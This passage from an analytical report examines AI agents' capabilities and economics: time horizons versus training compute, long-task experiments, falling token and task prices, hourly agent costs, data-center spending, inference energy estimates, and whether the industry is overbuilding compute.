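A third weakness is that V3.2 generally needs more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro to produce equally good answers. On contest programming, an experimental version that DeepSeek allowed to reason for longer earned a rating of 2701, almost matching Gemini's 2708, but it averaged 77,000 tokens per problem to Gemini's 22,000. For an agent that performs millions of tasks, the extra tokens could soon cost more than the training that might have avoided them.

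Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. V3.2 fits that estimate fairly well, since DeepSeek considered it comparable to GPT-5, released four months earlier. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* says the gap on complex tasks appeared to be widening. An average over many tests can hide a longer delay in agent work, where developers need expensive training environments as well as a good base model.

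### Whether more training compute makes longer tasks possible

Time horizons and training compute have both grown quickly since 2019, so it is easy to conclude that one caused the other. The trouble is that training methods improved over the same years. METR's doubling time of 196 days means that horizons grew about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year and that methods became about three times as efficient. If compute alone drove the trend, a fit to these rates would give:

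**Time horizon ∝ compute^0.86**

If better methods count as much as the same factor of additional compute, the fit becomes:

**Time horizon ∝ (compute × efficiency of methods)^0.5**

Ten times the compute extends the horizon 7-fold in the first case and about 3-fold in the second. The two equations match the trend equally well, and so would one that used only the calendar date. GPT-5 is useful evidence because it broke the pattern by doing better than GPT-4.5, probably with less compute.

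Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to allow for this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They assumed that better methods depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments, and concluded that growth in time horizons should be proportional to growth in compute. If spending on compute slowed as OpenAI's projections implied, a one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive about seven years later than if the simple trend continued. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, for which they had little experimental evidence.

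A later METR study points to another cause of recent progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR ruled out additional compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The finding also concerns only the change in pace, so compute could still have been essential to Anthropic's progress before and after the speed-up.

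Experiments on models of different sizes avoid some of these problems. Sinha and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), gave models a long but very simple task. Each model received a list that paired words with numbers, and in each round it had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the information the model needed, so the task tested only whether it could keep going without error.

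Larger models kept the total correct for many more rounds than smaller ones in the same family, even when the smaller models were almost perfect in the first round. This fits the rule that tiny differences in accuracy per step become large differences over a long task. Models also made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors in the context, which reasoning before each answer fixed but a larger model did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single response, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

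Comparing models within a family gives better evidence for the value of size than comparing models from different years, because the developer trained the models in each family in similar ways. The task is artificial, though, because an agent with a tool for running code could write a short program to add the numbers instead of keeping the total itself.

### Long tasks that small models can do

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

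The researchers split the work into single moves. Each run of the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had only to give the next move. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, then kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. When there are two competing answers, and each vote is right with probability p, the chance of choosing the right one is:

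**P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)**

Here k is the required lead. If p is 99.8%, a system that takes one vote per move would almost certainly make an error within a few thousand moves. With a lead of three, the chance of a wrong move falls to about 8 in a billion, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without error is about 99%. This requires at least three votes per move, or more than three million runs of the model.

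Few long tasks are like the Tower of Hanoi. The strategy was known in advance, each move depended only on a short description of the current position, and equally good answers were identical, so votes were easy to count. When Lee, Erdogan and colleagues used voting for agents on real websites, more votes lowered the success rate. METR's definition of a long task excludes work that people could easily divide into independent pieces. Its typical example is repairing a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. The moves in the Tower of Hanoi must also be made in order, but choosing the next one doesn't require remembering the earlier ones.

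Small agents have also done well after training on one kind of work. Wu and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the TravelPlanner benchmark. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model without this training, succeeded there less than 15% of the time.

| Parameters | Before training | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 6.9% | 34.9% |
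| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 62.8% |

The reinforcement learning made five passes over 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass. If the 40,000 attempts averaged 10,300 tokens, as the examples did, training the largest model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Alibaba used more than 30,000 times as much to pre-train that model on 18 trillion tokens. Each plan took only about nine tool calls, and the tools searched a local database at no cost. Size still mattered, since the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded almost twice as often as the smallest one after similar training.

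Such training can make an agent better at one job but worse at others. Wu and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of general knowledge questions. Its average score was 41.9% after training on the examples, and fell to 36.7% after further training with the reward that worked best for travel planning. A different reward raised the score slightly.

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models for web research, a broader job that can involve long searches and written reports. They used 8,000 artificial tasks and divided each task's requirements into a tree of smaller criteria, so that the agent could earn partial credit. Their largest model, with 35 billion parameters, scored 64.6% on BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 19 times as many parameters, scored 67.6% with a similar method of clearing its context.

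QUEST's small size doesn't reflect some of the compute behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tasks, GPT-5 wrote programs to grade the objective ones, and a research agent from Alibaba supplied the examples that QUEST learned to imitate. GPT-5-mini also summarized QUEST's findings whenever its context filled up. Xie and colleagues could train a small agent cheaply because companies had already paid to train larger models, as was also true of the cheap reasoning models of early 2025.

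## 2025 to 2026: cheaper tokens and the total demand for computing power

An agent's cost includes both its training and the tokens it uses on every task. Tokens from a model of a given quality have become much cheaper since 2021, but spending on the data centers that produce them has kept rising, and by 2026 the industry was still short of computing power.

### What happened to the price of a token

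In late 2021 a million tokens from GPT-3 cost $60, according to price records kept by Epoch AI. By March 2023 OpenAI charged $2 for a million tokens from a better model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch AI used such records to measure how quickly the price of reaching a given score on six tests fell. Depending on the score, it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. The steepest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

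Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each level and found that prices fell much more slowly. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a single capability score for each model, estimated from many public tests. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, because companies rarely change the price of an existing model. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of that decline occurred when companies launched new models at about the same price as the weaker models they surpassed.

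The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 was responsible for about a third of the February drop. Zhu's index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate fall or rise.

Zhu warns that these rates depend heavily on the tests behind the capability scores. Of the nine main tests that Zhu could check, six worked differently for newer models, possibly because the questions had leaked into their training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the estimated decline from 40% a year to 29%, and the uncertainty range then included the possibility of no decline. The study also uses list prices, so it leaves out bulk discounts and the lower prices for cached tokens, which matter a great deal for agents.

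A customer who always moved to the cheapest adequate model would not have saved much more than this. Zhu found that the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by about 37% a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, the lowest price fell by about 57% a year. Both declines are far slower than Epoch AI's 40-fold yearly fall, which is for a different period and level of performance.

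### What happened to the price of a task

The cost of having a model repair a program depends on the number of tokens it uses as well as their price. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running models on three tests. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a whole test by the lowest available prices at the time. They then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025.

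| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 times |
| Practice version of the AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 times |

Software repair is the only agent task of the three, and it has the weakest evidence. The estimate uses 13 data points, and its interval starts below 1, so the cost may have risen. Gundlach and colleagues also had no historical prices for cached tokens, which make up much of the cost of this test, so they used current prices.

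To find out how much of the fall came from better methods, they looked at open-weight models. Many companies can sell access to such a model, which leaves little room for high profit margins. Costs for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, so better methods account for the remaining factor of roughly 3. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the yearly improvement in training methods, although the two measure different things.

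Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model at any given time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues use an example to explain how both trends can hold. If tokens become 10 times cheaper, but raising the score by one more percentage point takes 100 times as many, the best result costs 10 times as much as before. About half of the progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending, compared with much less on the other two tests.

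Tokens can also become more expensive while the task gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the total cost was about a third as much. Since it used 8.6 times fewer tokens, each one must have cost nearly three times as much.

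Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task across the market but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. Three versions of the calculation gave yearly changes in different directions, and all their intervals included zero. The main problem was that each model's token use per task came from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Zhu also withdrew a result on task prices that had appeared in the first version of the paper. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman, whose work Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to confirm or contradict it.

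### The hourly cost of an agent

These studies mostly hold the difficulty of the work constant, but people keep giving agents harder work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord asks how much it costs to run agents at the limit of what they can do. He divides the cost of attempting a task by the time a skilled person would need. An agent that spends $20 attempting a two-hour task therefore costs $10 an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

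Ord read the costs from a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. METR's human engineers cost about $120 an hour. The agents cost more per hour on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete half the time.

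These figures are for attempts, and an agent fails about half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. If each retry had the same chance of success and failures were easy to recognize, a finished task would cost twice as much on average, or $700 an hour for o3.

Ord describes this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising. The chart covers only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's price, so those estimates may be several times too high. Epoch AI pointed out in its reply that comparing models at their limits also can't show how the price of a particular task changes after launch. It estimated that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

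At that rate, o3's $350 would fall to the human price of $120 in about six to eight months. Ord and Epoch AI can therefore both be right, since the newest agents may cost too much for their longest tasks and the same tasks may become affordable within a year. But if customers then move on to longer tasks, their bills may not fall. Epoch AI accepts that the decline may slow, because very small models may never be good general agents, and tests tend to overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

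### How much companies spent

Cheaper tokens did not lead to smaller data centers. The figures below measure different things, and some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending pays for data centers listed in other rows.

| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investment planned by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, as of April 2025 | 2025 | $315 billion |
| Capital spending by large technology companies, Epoch AI's count | Last quarter of 2025 | $140.6 billion |
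| The same count | First quarter of 2026 | $156.1 billion |
| Capital spending expected from the largest cloud companies, as of April 2026 | 2026 | Nearly $700 billion |
| OpenAI's commitment to spend on compute | 2026 | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure | Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |

The 2025 plan comes from the Goldman Sachs analysis by Long, and the expected total for 2026 comes from Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the quarterly totals, and Epoch AI (2026) also reports OpenAI's commitment. Some of the capital spending pays for leases and power contracts for future data centers, or for keeping existing systems running, rather than for chips that are ready to use.

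Anthropic's figure, from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, is almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown at a similar pace, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

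Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that the number of tokens the world could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. They concluded that a shortage was close or had already begun. They acknowledged that the two rates are hard to compare directly, and Epoch AI published their analysis as informal opinion.

Axios called the combination of falling costs and rising spending a "Classic Jevons Paradox". That would require the lower prices to have caused the extra use, which the data can't establish. Even if prices were the only cause of a tenfold yearly rise in tokens, the implied price elasticity of demand would depend almost entirely on the choice of price index. With Zhu's 40% yearly fall in price, the elasticity would have to be about 4.5, which is extraordinarily high. With the 5- to 10-fold fall that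 Gundlach and colleagues found for the cheapest capable models, it would be between 1 and 1.4, which is much more plausible.

Agents also became more capable as prices fell. In January 2025 they could hardly order groceries, but a year later they were repairing software, so customers would probably have used them more even at the old prices. The cleanest test of the effect of price would be a price cut on an unchanged model, but large cuts of this kind are rare in Zhu's data.

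### A billion queries a day

The energy that chips use gives another way to estimate total demand. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, modeled it for large language models running on well-used servers. All of them work for Microsoft, which runs such servers. In simplified form, their model is:

**Energy per query (Wh) = overhead × server power (kW) × output tokens / (3.6 × tokens per second)**

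- Overhead covers cooling and other losses in the data center, and is about 1.2 in a typical case.
- Server power is about 7 kilowatts for a server with eight H100 chips, roughly 70% of its maximum.
- Tokens per second is the server's output for all its users together.
- Dividing by 3.6 converts the result to watt-hours.

They ran the calculation 10,000 times with varying inputs. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, a query with a typical output of 300 tokens used about 0.31 watt-hours. At that level, the server would be generating about 2,300 tokens per second. The energy figure is close to the 0.34 watt-hours that Altman gave for an average ChatGPT query and the 0.24 watt-hours that Google measured for a typical request to its Gemini app. A long query, with a typical output of 5,000 tokens, used 3.91 watt-hours.

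Oviedo and colleagues then supposed that people send a billion queries a day:

| Scenario | Energy per day |
|---|---|
| All ordinary queries | 0.7 gigawatt-hours |
| 10% long queries | 1.7 gigawatt-hours |
| 10% long queries, with systems 1.5 to 3 times more efficient | 0.8 gigawatt-hours |

The first total is higher than one billion times 0.31 watt-hours because a minority of longer answers raises the average. It also includes an extra 31% for uneven demand, spare servers and networking.

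Even with the efficiency improvements, long queries more than double the total energy use. In the last row, the improvements cancel almost all the growth from long queries, but with ordinary queries alone, the same improvements would cut energy use to about 0.33 gigawatt-hours.

The model also assumes 500 input tokens per query and attributes nearly all the energy use to output. That suits a chatbot writing a long answer, but most of the tokens an agent processes are input. In the coding runs that Smékal measured, output made up 3.6% of tokens at low effort and 2.5% at maximum effort. At those rates, an agent that writes 5,000 tokens would process around 140,000 to 200,000 in total. Most of these would be read from a cache, but 6,000 to 9,000 would still be new input, at least 12 times the 500 that the model assumes.

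Prices give a rough idea of how much energy this omits. In Smékal's runs, input accounted for about half the cost. If it also accounted for half the energy, the long queries would use twice as much as the model predicts, and the total in the second scenario would rise from 1.7 to about 2.7 gigawatt-hours. Prices include profits and are a poor guide to electricity use, so this estimate only shows that the omission could be large.

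Agents can also write far more than 5,000 tokens. The 50-round agent from the earlier example adds 2,000 tokens per round. If the model writes half of these, it produces 50,000 tokens, which would use about 39 watt-hours by the same method. If 1% of a billion daily queries were tasks like this, they would add about 0.4 gigawatt-hours a day, not counting the energy for input.

Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out tool calls and long-context management, and that it probably underestimates the energy used for very long outputs. They also note that efficiency may increase AI use. Their scenarios hold the number of queries at a billion a day, although ChatGPT alone was receiving 2.5 billion a day by July 2025. The model is reasonable for chat, but its third scenario is not a forecast for agents.

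### How much of the growth comes from agents

No public figures divide the industry's computing power between agents and chatbots. Such a division would be hard to guess from the number of users, because a few agent tasks can outweigh a great many chats. If an agent task uses m times as much compute as a chat, and agents handle a share a of all requests, then:

**Agents' share of inference compute = a × m / (1 − a + a × m)**

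With caching, the 50-round agent uses 108 times as much compute as a short chat. If 1% of requests were tasks like that, agents would use 52% of the compute for running models. If that 1% were simple tasks that used only four times as much compute as a short chat, agents would use about 4%.

The closest thing to a public breakdown comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models and has published data on 100 trillion tokens. Oviedo and colleagues say these data are consistent with long queries making up roughly half of all tokens, as their 10% scenario implies. However, a long query may be an agent's work or a chatbot reasoning about a single mathematics problem. OpenRouter's customers are also unlikely to be typical, since they have chosen a service for switching between models.

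AI companies have complained of computing shortages without directly blaming agents. In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh relays a New York Times report from Anthropic's 2026 developer conference, where Amodei said rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power. Parekh connects the growth to two of Anthropic's agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. This explanation is Parekh's, but it is plausible because both products were popular with developers and businesses. Anthropic also needs computing power to train new models.

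Judging by the energy model, ordinary chat accounts for little of the demand. A billion queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, an average of 30 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 28,000 H100 chips. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries would need about 71,000. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so chat would occupy about 4% of them. The real share is probably higher, since OpenAI needs spare capacity for busy hours and many chats include long documents or reasoning. Still, most of its computing power must go to something else, which could include agents but also training, experiments, images and video.

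The agents' share is even harder to estimate beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. Large technology companies also use AI chips for their own services and rent them to other businesses, some of which run agents.

Hardware makers are building chips that suit agents better. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which agents need for their long contexts. Counting FLOP alone therefore understates how many more agents the new chips can run, but neither figure measures how many agents people actually ran.

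### Whether the industry is building too much

The argument that companies are overbuilding starts with efficiency. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given task to about a third each year, and the world's chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, then the number of such tasks has to grow about tenfold each year to keep the chips equally busy. The number could grow more slowly if tasks became harder, since each would use more compute. Either way, demand has to grow at a rate that few industries have sustained for long.

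Past forecasts of computing's energy use give another reason for doubt. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 prediction that the internet could use half of the electricity in the United States by 2010, but data centers reached only about 2%. They think AI may follow the same pattern, and that efficiency measures nearly ready for use could together cut the energy per query to between an eighth and a twentieth of its current level. If companies adopted all of these measures quickly, existing data centers could do much more work, and some of those under construction might stand partly empty.

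There were also signs of financial strain in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest AI developers were planning projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits could pay for. According to Axios, investors had become less eager to buy OpenAI's shares because of its heavy spending on compute. The agents also did not yet match good employees. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

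The strongest evidence on the other side is that the data centers already built were in use. Axios reported in April that even record spending was buying too little compute to meet demand, and in November Epoch AI said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Zhu found that token prices stopped falling in early 2026, which would fit a shortage but could have other causes. Epoch AI also concluded from Anthropic's experience that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

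A shortage at current prices is weaker evidence of demand if those prices are below cost. Zhu notes that AI companies may subsidize their prices or set them for strategic reasons, and that some customers would then leave if charged the full cost. In that case, Epoch AI's figure of tenfold growth in demand would overstate what people are willing to buy at full cost.

Present shortages are also weak evidence of how much demand there will be for the data centers that open in a few years. Suppose every chip is in use today, capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, and growth in the demand for compute slows to twofold. After one year, demand would have doubled, but only about 61% of the capacity would be in use. Companies can therefore be short of computing power in 2026 and still have ordered too much for 2028. Whether they have depends largely on how quickly agents become reliable enough for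 customers to pay for longer tasks.
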